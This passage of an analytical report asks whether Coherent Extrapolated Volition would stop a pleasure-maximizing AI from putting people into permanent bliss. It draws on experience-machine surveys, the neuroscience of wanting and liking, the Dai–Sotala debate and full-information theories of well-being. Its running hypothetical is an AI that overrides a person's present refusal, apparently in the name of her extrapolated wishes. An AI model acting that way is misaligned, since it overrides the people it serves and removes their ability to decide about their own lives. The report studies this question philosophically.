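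However, these people would lose everyone they had ever known, as well as a familiar routine, if they left the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011. In his survey, which stressed that people would have to start their lives over in reality, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. It is not irrational to stay for a husband or child, even if they exist only in the program. Rowland adds that the reversal cannot remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

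Weijers tried to get rid of the bias by asking about a stranger. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and asked what would be best for Boris himself. The machine won narrowly, with 54.5 percent. (Rowland gives the number of respondents as 82, but Weijers's own notes give 77, which fits the percentage better.)

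That is about 40 points more than the 16 percent who accepted Nozick's original machine. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of the difference to rewording the story to remove irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to giving the stranger an evenly divided past. If he is right, most of the apparent consensus against the machine came from how Nozick told the story.

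### Machines, pills and absent families

Distrust of machines may explain some of the remaining refusals. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill". They found that 29 percent of people would use the machine, while 53 percent would take the pill. People are used to swallowing pills, and taking one doesn't involve floating in a tank.

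A person who takes the pill also gives up less of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, somewhat as amphetamines do. They can still see their friends and go to work, though their feelings may no longer suit the occasion. The 24-point rise therefore reflects both less fear of technology and a smaller loss of reality, and the survey can't separate the two effects. It does suggest that many people who would refuse to leave the real world don't strongly object to artificial pleasure itself.

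People's answers depend heavily on what happens to others. In his 2018 talk, Weijers described asking 140 American adults about a machine that offered a life vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 42 percent said they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family, friends and dependents had already gone into separate machines. They could never contact these people again, but inside the machine they would seem to meet enhanced versions of them. In this group, 68 percent said they should accept. Many of the people who would have refused the first offer apparently valued reality mainly because their family and friends were in it.

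Weijers also found that people in the first group were more likely to accept if they had felt depressed during the past week or were interested in virtual reality. He cautioned that he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number. If the link with depression is real, it would fit the case of Ines, who said yes at the end of a bad week.

Rowland had found a flaw in the original Boris survey, and the surveys in Weijers's talk share it. Because the machine was so much more enjoyable than real life, a person could value reality for its own sake and still choose the machine. Suppose that *v* is the value someone places on living in reality, measured in units of pleasure, and that *p*ₘ and *p*ᵣ are the pleasures of the machine and of real life. That person chooses reality only when

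*v* > *p*ₘ − *p*ᵣ.

A hedonist has a *v* of zero. Someone with a positive *v* will still plug in if the difference in pleasure is large enough. De Brigard's results fit this pattern, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

To find out whether *v* is zero, Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and surveyed 81 people online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

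| The choice | Surveyed by | Chose the artificial option |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger picks machine or reality, equally happy in both | Rowland | just under 10% |
| Leave reality for Nozick's machine | Weijers, 2012 survey | 16% |
| Leave reality for a machine, short version | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Leave reality for a vastly more enjoyable machine | Weijers, 2018 talk | 42% |
| Stay in the machine or become a millionaire in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
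| Take an experience pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| A stranger picks machine or reality, much happier in the machine | Weijers, 2012 survey | 54.5% |
| Leave reality after family and friends have entered machines | Weijers, 2018 talk | 68% |
| Stay in the machine or go to prison | De Brigard | 87% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Rowland's survey because the survey left out the answer a hedonist would give, that the two lives are equally good. This seems too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who had no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

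A better objection is that choosing the real life in this version means giving up no pleasure. Even someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters should therefore choose it, in case they are wrong. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think judgments about such equal lives are biased, also suggest that people may prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it can do some good in the world even if it is no better for the person living it.

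### What the surveys can say about imposed bliss

That last explanation is a much bigger problem for a philosopher of well-being than for a supporter of CEV, because Premise 1 concerns everything people want, and people want to do some good in the world. When Weijers's students wrote that they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, he counted them as failing to follow the rules. But as evidence of what the students want, those answers show that they care about more than their own pleasure.

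This helps CEV only up to a point, because caring about other people is compatible with wanting everyone to have as much pleasure as possible. An AI that maximized pleasure would put Ines's daughter in bliss too, so she wouldn't be left missing her mother. If Ines objected only because her daughter would suffer, she would then have no objection left. The same is probably true of many people, since 68 percent would follow their families into the machines. Ines would still object if she wants to know her daughter and be known by her, because they couldn't do that in separate tanks.

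The machines in these surveys also offer a much richer life than the outcome in premise 1. Boris would still seem to strive for goals, make decisions and grieve, so recommending this life to him is different from recommending that he lie motionless on the ground with every pleasure circuit at its maximum. Muehlhauser used a starker version in 2011. Scientists would give a person maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever interfere. He reported that most people turn this down, though he gave no figures.

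However, the difference in pleasure would be far greater than in any survey, and by Rowland's reasoning, a large enough difference would outweigh any fixed value people place on reality. But the comparison with ordinary life is misleading, because an AI able to maximize pleasure could also make real life much better. It could treat Ines's back, find her a shorter shift, and give her something like Hindriks and Douven's pill. She would then have her daughter, her bus and most of the pleasure. Premise 1 requires only one achievable alternative that she likes better than bliss alone, and this is a strong candidate for anyone who puts even a modest value on reality. This reply is weaker for the distant galaxies, where the choice is between ecstatic minds and some other use of the matter, which none of these surveys covered.

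### Wanting without liking

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism in 2000 by arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including those that seem to go against it. On this view, people turn down the machine because the thought of plugging in distresses them now. That could well be true of some people, just as some put off going to the dentist because they dread it. But if all desire came from pleasure, wanting and enjoying should rarely occur separately. However, neuroscientists have found creatures in which each occurs without the other.

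Animals can't describe enjoyment, so researchers measure it by counting facial reactions to tastes. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes how studies have used these reactions to locate the brain's hedonic hotspots. Researchers measure wanting by whether an animal approaches a reward, works for it or consumes it.

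Throughout the 1990s, most neuroscientists who studied emotion believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge had believed it too, until his own experiments in the late 1980s contradicted this. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two brain regions important for reward. These rats never chose to eat or drink and pursued no other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike the taste.

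In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls using electrodes to increase dopamine release in rats, which made them intensely eager to eat but did not make them enjoy food more. This result makes it less clear that the rats that pressed a bar for current in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment felt bliss. They may have kept pressing because they wanted the next pulse, whether or not they enjoyed the last one.

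Human studies followed from about 2000. Drugs that block dopamine made people want cocaine, heroin or food less, without lowering their ratings of how pleasant these were. Parkinson's patients, who lack dopamine, rated milkshakes as normally pleasant even when they were apathetic about getting one. Some newer Parkinson's drugs, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or hobbies in 15 percent or more of patients. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than they did before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

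A few people have had electrodes in comparable places. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a young man, known as B-19, who stimulated his own brain more than a thousand times in a session and protested when they disconnected him. He reported pleasure, but a powerful urge could also explain the frantic pressing, so his behavior doesn't show how much pleasure he felt. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and she began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, and then demanded it back.

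Muehlhauser also relied on an experiment with salt. Rats normally dislike water saltier than the sea, but if experimenters first deprive them of sodium, the same water attracts them at once, before they have ever enjoyed it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching reversal in dopamine neurons. Their activity drops below its resting level when a normal rat tastes salt, but when a deprived rat tastes salt, it peaks higher than it does for sugar. So an animal can want something without remembering any pleasure from it. But *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that sodium deprivation also makes salt taste good. The rat therefore wants something it is about to enjoy, which a hedonist can accept.

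Specialists still disagree about how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. Robinson and Berridge say that most emotion researchers no longer think dopamine causes pleasure. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a rival theory, in which the brain specifies each goal only once, and this specification produces both the motivation to pursue the goal and the pleasure of reaching it. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) therefore calls the separation "apparent". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that wanting and liking can separate, but adds that this often involves artificial interference with dopamine or a condition such as addiction.

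### Whether unwanted urges count as values

Muehlhauser concluded from the research available in 2011 that people want more than pleasure, and that neuroscience had confirmed a view previously supported only by intuition. He was arguing against people who thought they could make an AI safe by programming it to maximize pleasure.

He was right that expected pleasure does not drive everything people do. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and insisted that both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. It is hard to explain this by any pleasure they felt or expected.

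But nobody would say that these people *valued* the tiny dose. Berridge distinguishes the wanting that dopamine produces, which is a pull towards a reward or anything that signals one, from a considered desire for a goal. Normally the pull adds urgency to the desire, but in addiction the two can conflict. People may feel an intense urge for a drug they no longer expect to enjoy, even though they sincerely wish to quit. The woman with the electrode had a similar conflict, and asked her family to protect her from the stimulation she wanted.

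An AI following CEV ought to side with the woman who asked for protection. CEV extrapolates what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, so the AI should discount urges that people disown. Extrapolation would therefore probably remove the clearest examples of wanting without liking. This lets a hedonist accept every experiment above and call the results malfunctions. On this account, people with healthy brains want what they will enjoy, and idealization repairs the brains of those who don't. Rolls's remark about artificial interference fits this reply well, and the evidence from salt-deprived rats is not enough to answer it.

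One of Muehlhauser's readers noticed another gap in the inference. If wanting is a separate process in the brain from pleasure, an AI could stimulate both and keep people permanently eager and delighted. Finding that the two are separate therefore doesn't show whether people care about anything outside their own minds. Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill is relevant to that question, because he considered what the pill would do and preferred to make real discoveries.

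The research does weaken one common argument for hedonism, that people must really want pleasure because they pursue pleasant things so energetically. If an animal can pursue something more vigorously without enjoying it more, then pursuit is poor evidence of enjoyment. A hedonist then needs some other way to show that people who say they want truth or friendship only want the feelings that come with them.

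Premise 1 therefore depends mainly on what people choose on reflection. The 73 out of 81 respondents in Rowland's survey are good evidence that most people give reality some weight, even allowing for those who were hedging. The other surveys suggest that for many people this weight is modest, and that company matters more to them than reality. Since an AI could offer most of the pleasure without taking away people's company, a modest weight is probably enough to support the premise for people's own lives. However, the respondents were mostly students and American internet users, and their answers reflect what they want now, before having felt the pleasure on offer.

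## Whether knowing what bliss feels like would change what people want

Ines has never felt the pleasure on offer either. If this is a gap in her knowledge, the "knew more" clause requires an AI following CEV to fill it, and premise 2 depends on what she would want with that knowledge. Her refusal might be like Fred's request for box A.

Yudkowsky described Fred's mistake in four ways: Fred would have been happier with box B, he would look back and wish he had chosen it, he wanted the diamond and not box A itself, and he would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact. All four apply to Fred, but not all of them clearly apply to Ines. She would be happier after the operation and would never regret it, so by the standards of happiness and regret, she is wrong to refuse. But she is asking for the wrong box only if she wants her daughter's company just for the pleasure it gives her, rather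 than for its own sake. It is also unclear whether the feel of bliss is a simple fact, like the location of a diamond. The later wording on Arbital, "We knew everything the AI knew", doesn't settle this, because an AI might know exactly which neurons fire during bliss without having felt it.

### Dai's argument and Sotala's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised the problem on LessWrong in January 2010, during a discussion of whether an AI should put everyone into permanent bliss. His argument runs as follows:

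1. People who refuse bliss have never felt it.
2. An AI that follows idealized wishes works out what people would want if they knew more.
3. How bliss feels is one of the things they don't know.
4. The AI might therefore conclude that they would choose bliss if they knew how it felt, and that this is what they truly prefer.

Dai claimed only that knowing what bliss feels like might change what people want, and he supported this with a comparison to pain. Someone who had never been in much pain might accept a year of torture in return for an extra year of ordinary life, and would be making a mistake. People who know only ordinary pleasures could be making a similar mistake about bliss.

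Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, disagreed, arguing in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) that people can be wrong about whether they will like something but not about whether they want it. Sotala starts from the finding that the brain produces wanting and liking separately, so bliss need not make anyone want more of it. A surgeon could design the bliss so that Ines wanted nothing else, or didn't care whether it continued, or enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Her wishes afterwards would depend on the design, so they can't show that she is wrong to refuse now. Sotala argues that when someone wants a thing only after trying it, the experience has changed their brain and given them a new want, rather than revealed a mistake.

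In Sotala's test case, which reverses the operation, scientists rewire a man to feel excruciating pain and to try to stay in it. If the pain stops, he compulsively looks for a way to bring it back. He might now say he had been wrong not to want this, but hardly anyone would think that made the rewiring acceptable.

Sotala's example is a good objection to counting the approval of people who are already in bliss. Kaufman's *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) guards against the same error by considering only people's current preferences, since anyone forced into bliss might then strongly prefer to stay there. But Dai had not relied on such approval, as Sotala acknowledged in a correction to his post. In Dai's version, the AI works out what people would choose if they knew how a state felt, before anyone has altered them. The man in Sotala's example would obviously say no under those conditions.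 So the example leaves open whether equally well-informed people would refuse bliss.

### Sushi, beef and two ice creams

Sotala's general claim is also too strong. One of Sotala's readers imagined a person who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, and then eats it all the time. Most people would say this person had been wrong about not wanting sushi. The reader compared this with a committed vegetarian who eats beef under coercion and likes it so much that he can't stop, although it causes him great distress. He seems to have been correct not to want beef. Both people acquired a strong desire by tasting something, so the new desire can't explain the difference. The reader explained it by saying that the vegetarian had a reason for refusing that had nothing to do with pleasure.

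Another reader thought the difference was in what people expect. The person who avoids sushi expects to dislike it and is wrong. Kaufman's example of a small child who begs for a hot coal is similar, because the child doesn't expect the burn. But someone who refuses bliss already expects to enjoy it immensely. On this view, Ines is mistaken if she refuses because she thinks bliss would feel empty, but not if she refuses because she wants to be with her daughter.

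Dai replied that knowing bliss is the best possible feeling tells people little if they don't know how good the best is. He asked Sotala to imagine two ice creams he had never tasted, one red and one blue. In the example, Sotala prefers the red one because he likes red, but an AI predicts that he would choose the blue one if he knew how both tasted. Dai suggested that Sotala would then switch to the blue one.

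Sotala said he would switch, but only because he had wanted the best-tasting ice cream all along and now knew which it was. If he had wanted the best-tasting ice cream that wasn't blue, the prediction would have given him no reason to switch. Someone who wants the best possible life that doesn't involve wireheading is in the same position. Sotala conceded that knowing exactly how good bliss was might sway some people, and that the AI's report could then properly lead them to switch.

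By this point they disagreed less than Sotala's title suggests, since both accepted that information can change a decision. If Ines wants only to feel good, and chooses her daughter and her bus because they seem likeliest to make her feel good, she is like someone choosing ice cream by its color rather than its taste. But if she wants to be with her daughter, she learns what she would give up for that when she learns how bliss feels.

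What Ines would give up could still change her answer, because Rowland's point about large differences in pleasure applies here too, and she has probably underestimated the difference. Dai's argument therefore applies to many people who are not hedonists. Sotala's rule against blue ice cream avoids the problem because it allows no exceptions, but the popularity of the experience pill suggests that many people have no strict rule against artificial pleasure.

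One participant called a strict rule against wireheading neurotic because there is no sharp line between wireheading and other improvements to the mind. People would welcome most small improvements, one after another, and just short of complete bliss they would clearly see the merit of the last step. On this argument, an AI would be right to correct their initial refusal, much as a doctor treats depression. But each step changes the mind that judges the next one. A similar series of steps could lead the man in Sotala's example into permanent agony if each one made him a little fonder of pain. Ines can welcome relief for her back and still object now to a later step that would remove her wish to see her daughter.

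### Ways in which a want can change

Dai proposed separating good changes of mind from bad ones by their cause, using a list he took mostly from another participant. The examples about Ines are this report's own.

| Cause of the change | Dai's verdict | An example for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | She works out what her own beliefs imply about the operation |
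| New evidence | Acceptable | She learns that a doctor can treat her back |
| Correcting a past error in reasoning | Acceptable | She notices that she has counted the same worry twice |
| Forgetting information | It depends | She forgets how much her daughter relies on her |
| A new error in reasoning | Unacceptable | She concludes from one bad week that all weeks will be bad |
| Unintentional physical change | Unacceptable | A head injury leaves her indifferent to other people |
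| Intentional physical change | It depends | She takes a drug to reduce a craving |
| Anything else | It depends | Her tastes drift for no clear reason |

Dai classed learning how bliss feels as new evidence. Sotala was not sure that even new evidence was always acceptable, since a person might not want to update on it. Another participant insisted that nobody should rewire a person without informed consent. Dai answered that he had never suggested forcing anyone, and that people who haven't tried wireheading should just be less sure they don't want it.

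The problem with Dai's placement is that a sample of bliss could both inform Ines and alter the circuits that produce her wants, as an addictive drug does. The list allows new evidence and excludes brain damage, but gives no way to separate them when one experience involves both.

### Facts, memories and the experience itself

An AI could try to avoid the second effect by giving its model of Ines only facts. Sotala gives the example of people choosing a home, who tend to underestimate how much travel time will affect their happiness and overestimate how much extra space will. Someone who wants to be happy can choose differently once they know this, without first living in each home. The AI could likewise give Ines evidence about how highly patients rate the pleasure, whether it fades, and what her daughter's next ten years would be like. But Sotala thought people already know the most important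 fact, that wireheading would feel better than anything else.

Dai meant the other kind of knowledge, of what it is like to be in a certain state. Sotala doubted that an AI could fully give this to someone who wasn't in that state. Remembering a great happiness doesn't make a person that happy again. The memory may bring back some of the happiness, a longing for it, bitterness that it is over, or nothing at all. Sotala argued that if the AI added a memory of bliss with no emotional associations, it would only be storing a known fact in a new format, which shouldn't change anyone's preferences.

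That seems right, but a memory without emotional associations isn't neutral. People who enjoy an ice cream normally remember it with some desire for another. If the AI removed that desire, Ines would be more likely to refuse bliss, and if it added a fierce longing, she would be more likely to accept. Nobody returns from permanent bliss, so there is no natural memory of it that the AI could use as a compromise. It would have to invent a temporary version and decide what she remembered.

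The wording of the question would matter too. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relatively uncontroversial that people are biased toward the future about purely hedonic experiences, meaning they care more about pleasures still to come than pleasures already over. A model of Ines who remembers a year of bliss may care little that she had it and still want another. The AI would learn more by asking her about future bliss than by asking whether the past year was worth it.

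Experiencing bliss would teach a person the most about it, but it would also change that person the most. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Muehlhauser and a co-author. He wrote that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat that hypothetical craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer it to work out how he would judge possible future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might later acquire. The AI would then know how strong the craving would be without giving it equal weight in his volition.

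This approach assumes that someone can know how an experience feels and still judge separately how much it matters. The philosopher Anton Tupa supports this assumption. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate, quotes him as doubting that "knowledge of what something is like is evaluative in any important sense". Pain is a hard case for Tupa because people who feel agony for the first time seem to learn that it is bad, not just how it feels. A hedonist would say that people who feel bliss likewise learn that it is good.

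There may also be no safe way for an AI to learn how bliss feels. Yudkowsky admitted in his comment that he had no good idea how a calculation could take conscious experiences into account without being conscious itself. He compared the problem to modeling how things get wet without modeling any water. If that can't be done, an AI that gave its model of Ines full knowledge of how bliss feels would have to create a mind that was actually in bliss.

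A little evidence comes from people who have felt something like this pleasure. One of Sotala's readers recalled an experiment in which people spent about a week carrying a device that let them stimulate their own reward centers. They liked it but went about their lives as usual, and only one used it more than ten times a day. When asked for a source, the reader could find only a retelling of an interview with Robert Heath, in which Heath said that people did not stimulate themselves constantly while they felt good, and that stimulation had a large effect only when they were depressed. This is weak evidence, and Heath's own patient B-19 behaved very differently. If the account is accurate, it shows that people can know how such stimulation feels and still spend most of their time on other things. It doesn't show that they would do the same after feeling the much greater pleasure that Ines's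 surgeon offers.

### Full-information theories of a good life

Philosophers met the same problem earlier, when they tried to define what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how their definitions grew. The simplest definition is that whatever people want is good for them, but someone may want a drug without knowing that it will harm them. So philosophers added that the person must have full information, be able to understand it, and reason well about how to get what they want. Finally, they added that the person must have experienced all the lives open to them, because people can't learn from a description how a life would affect them, just as they can't with a film. For Ines, those lives would include the one after the operation.

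In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who are fully acquainted with both options which they prefer. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, developed it in 1979 with a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly and vividly remind themselves of the relevant facts and see which desires survive. David Lewis thought people should judge an option after becoming fully acquainted with it in imagination.

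Sobel explains why such theories don't simply rely on what people want now. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it. Giving people information and experience is meant to show them accurately what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of ice cream flavors, in which tasters clean their palates between samples, try each flavor when equally hungry and vary the order.

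This supports Dai's side of the argument, since Sobel thinks an informed person should know things like how bliss feels. But Sobel's reasoning also supports a limit that Dai's list lacks. Cleaning tasters' palates helps them taste the ice cream, but addicting them to vanilla would not. By the same standard, a change to the model of Ines should count only to the extent that it gives her a more accurate idea of bliss or of the life she would lose, and any further craving the experience produced should not count.

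### Whether one mind can judge both lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubted that anyone could become fully informed in this way. He argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to experience another without bias. If the model of Ines tried bliss first, driving a bus would feel like withdrawal, and if she drove the bus first, bliss would remove the concerns she needed to compare the two.

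Sobel considered giving the judge amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. He objected that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that restoring so many memories might drive the judge insane. Muehlhauser and his co-author apply these objections to CEV. Ines would be remembering bliss when she was no longer blissful, so Sotala's doubt about whether such a memory contains enough of the original feeling applies here too.

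The philosopher Connie Rosati thought the problem was more fundamental than memory. Norlin (1995) reviews her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* under the same title and explains why she rejects the comparison with ice cream. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't give people new tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness does, because each life requires a different sort of person. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality left with which to prefer either.

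This is a serious problem for Dai's analogy. A person who has tasted blue ice cream still has the preferences they had before. But Ines's operation would leave her wanting nothing but bliss, so a model of her that fully appreciated the result from the inside could not also appreciate what it means to miss her daughter.

Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such a judge to be impossible, and that a theory could require people to know everything they can know instead of everything there is to know. Brandt had made a similar concession. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper quotes him as saying that people can't get everything "before the mind at the same time" and so must do the best they can. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never make a mistake. Muehlhauser and his co-author note that CEV doesn't need a perfect judge, because it is meant to discover with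 reasonable accuracy what people value, not to define it.

These replies work for most choices. An AI doesn't need to know exactly how much Ines would prefer nursing to driving a bus. But with bliss, the method of informing her could change the answer from no to yes, and the AI can't treat that as a small error.

Velleman (1988) adds in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that a fact's effect on motivation depends on how people represent it to themselves. The AI could tell Ines about bliss with a graph, a film of contented patients or a brief burst of the sensation. All three could be accurate and still lead to different choices. Making the alternatives equally vivid would be fairer, for example by pairing the burst of bliss with the full experience of her daughter's first evening alone. But it is hard to tell when two such different experiences are equally vivid.

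Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest a method, based on an idea of Bostrom's, that doesn't require a single judge to understand every life. The AI would model many versions of Ines with different histories and let them vote and trade. But the outcome would depend on which versions were included, and a designer could guarantee a majority for the operation by including enough versions from after it. The two authors recognize this kind of problem and warn that careless selection could produce a vote by the insane.

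As a simpler compromise, one of Sotala's readers proposed scoring each outcome by both a person's present wants and their later ones, and using the lower score. This fails because scores for wants have no natural zero. Suppose present Ines gives ordinary life 1 and bliss 0, while blissful Ines gives them 0 and 1. Adding 10 to both of one person's scores leaves that person's preferences unchanged. If the AI adds 10 to blissful Ines's scores, the lower scores are 1 for ordinary life and 0 for bliss, so ordinary life wins. If it adds 10 to present Ines's scores instead, the lower scores are 0 and 1, so bliss wins. The AI would need some further reason to choose one way of comparing the two sets of scores over another.

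### Advice from the informed self

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that the informed self should act as an adviser. Someone who already knows when every film starts would not want to look up the times, even though an uninformed person needs to. Railton therefore defined what is good for someone as what their informed self, thinking about their present situation, would want them to want. On this view, the informed Ines might long for bliss and still not recommend it to her present self.

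Shemmer points out that Railton doesn't say what standard the adviser should use to choose. A man may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make the extra cleaning good for the neighbor. The adviser, who is the person's informed self, could have equally self-interested wishes for the uninformed self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting what is good for someone.

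Shemmer proposes that the adviser should give only advice that they could, in principle, justify to the uninformed person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his uninformed self to follow him, but that would be unreasonable for the uninformed self.

Advice to choose bliss could be like a recommendation to try pineapple, or like a call to convert. If the adviser says how good bliss feels and admits that Ines would stop caring about her daughter, Ines can weigh one against the other. If the adviser can say only that the daughter no longer seems important once you feel bliss, then the adviser has been converted, and her advice should not count. Shemmer's condition is close to Yudkowsky's idea of distance, since both depend on what someone could explain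 to the person as they are now.

Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Beaulieu (1997) replies that the motives the theory informs already include people's ideals, so the adviser's wishes would reflect the kind of person they hope to be. If Ines's ideal is to stay with her daughter, her adviser would start with that ideal too. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's assumption that something can be good for a person only if they are able to care about it. Rejecting it may help a theory of well-being, but it does little for CEV, which depends on what people would want.

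Even an adviser who shares Ines's ideals could have a distorted view of her life. Sobel feared that an informed self who had grown used to perfection might think the ordinary self better off dead, just as people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage. An adviser who had just felt bliss could recommend the operation for the same reason. In his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky attributed this reaction to how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation. Losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please.

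Suppose bliss would give Ines 90 more units of pleasure, and everything she would lose is worth *V* in the same units. If losses count double, she would refuse bliss from her present position if 2*V* were greater than 90, which means *V* above 45. An adviser in bliss who still valued those things would return to ordinary life only if *V* were greater than 2 × 90, or 180. For any *V* between 45 and 180, each would prefer to stay where she was. Yudkowsky would have the AI remove this effect by comparing the outcomes themselves, so Ines would refuse only if *V* were above 90. This corrects the adviser's bias toward staying in bliss, but it also means Ines would accept bliss when *V* is between 45 and 90, which she would otherwise have refused.

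### What "knew more" would have to mean

CEV is most likely to stop an AI from maximizing pleasure if "knew more" covers only facts people can learn without feeling the pleasure. Ines would then change her mind only if she had been wrong about something like her back or her daughter's needs. But this reading leaves out how her options would feel, which Sobel and other full-information theorists consider essential. It would also be hard to apply consistently, since an AI should surely consider how a burn feels when a child asks for a hot coal.

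CEV would not stop the AI from maximizing pleasure if the AI puts its model of Ines through the operation and then follows the resulting person's wishes. The same method would also require the AI to endorse the agony of the man in Sotala's example, because any state would pass if it made people want to stay in it, however terrible it was.

The most defensible reading lies between these. The AI would give its model of Ines as accurate an idea as possible of how bliss feels and of the life she would lose, then judge both by her present values. This fits Sobel's reason for informing people, Railton's adviser and Yudkowsky's remark about heroin. Her values could still develop through argument and reflection, but the AI would not count a craving that the experience created.

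On this reading, she would refuse if being with her daughter still mattered more to her once she understood how great the extra pleasure was. The AI should also compare bliss with the best life it could give her while she kept her daughter, which would make refusal easier. But people whose attachment to reality is as modest as the surveys suggest might still accept. Yudkowsky does not choose between these readings in his original text, so the programmers who wrote the initial dynamic would have to decide what kind of knowledge to add, and their decision could determine whether Ines ended up in bliss.

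## Whether careful reflection could end in hedonism

An AI that judges bliss by Ines's values also has to let those values develop. The "thought faster" clause gives her time to consider arguments new to her, including arguments about what is worth wanting. A few philosophers believe that good reasoning leads people to hedonism, even if they dislike it at first. If they are right, Ines could know exactly what she would lose by having the operation, reason without mistakes, and still ask for it, which would make Premise 2 false.

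### An argument from moral error

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024) he argues that this hardly matters, because moral intuitions are so often wrong. He begins with four claims:

- When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
- Moral disagreement is widespread.
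- If many beliefs about a subject are mistaken, people should keep only the ones that come from a reliable process.
- If many moral beliefs are mistaken, no process for forming them is reliable.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has to give up every moral belief. Sinhababu makes one exception to the last claim. He argues that phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward to see what an experience is like, is about as reliable as eyesight. Just as people looking at a lemon can tell that their experience is bright, people feeling pleasure can tell that their experience is good. He says that when he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and the doubt goes away. He concludes that people should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and doubt every other moral claim.

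Sinhababu's evidence of moral disagreement includes the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats the killings as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. A critic might say that people disagree about morality mainly because they disagree about facts, but Sinhababu thinks the factual beliefs are often excuses. For example, people who already feel justified in eating meat find it easy to believe that animals suffer little. He admits that nobody can say precisely how much disagreement his argument needs.

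Even if Sinhababu is right about history, the people whose mistakes he cites had not gone through anything like CEV's extrapolation. Yudkowsky expected better information and more thought to remove many disagreements, so the errors of Homer's Greeks are weak evidence about what extrapolated Greeks would believe. Sinhababu's partial answer is that philosophers usually reflect by adjusting their moral beliefs until they fit together, which won't repair those beliefs if they were unreliable to begin with.

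The claim that every moral disagreement involves a mistake depends on objective moral facts. Sinhababu assumes there are such facts, but the theory behind CEV does not. On Arbital, Yudkowsky identifies what is right, as a given person uses the word, with the extrapolated volition of that person's brain. If Ines and Telemachus would still differ after ideal reflection, they mean different things by "right", and neither is wrong about a fact that both were trying to detect. A supporter of CEV can therefore reject the argument's first step. But the AI has to predict what people would want, and many people believe in objective moral facts. The argument could change what those people want even if the AI's designers reject it.

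### Feeling good and being good

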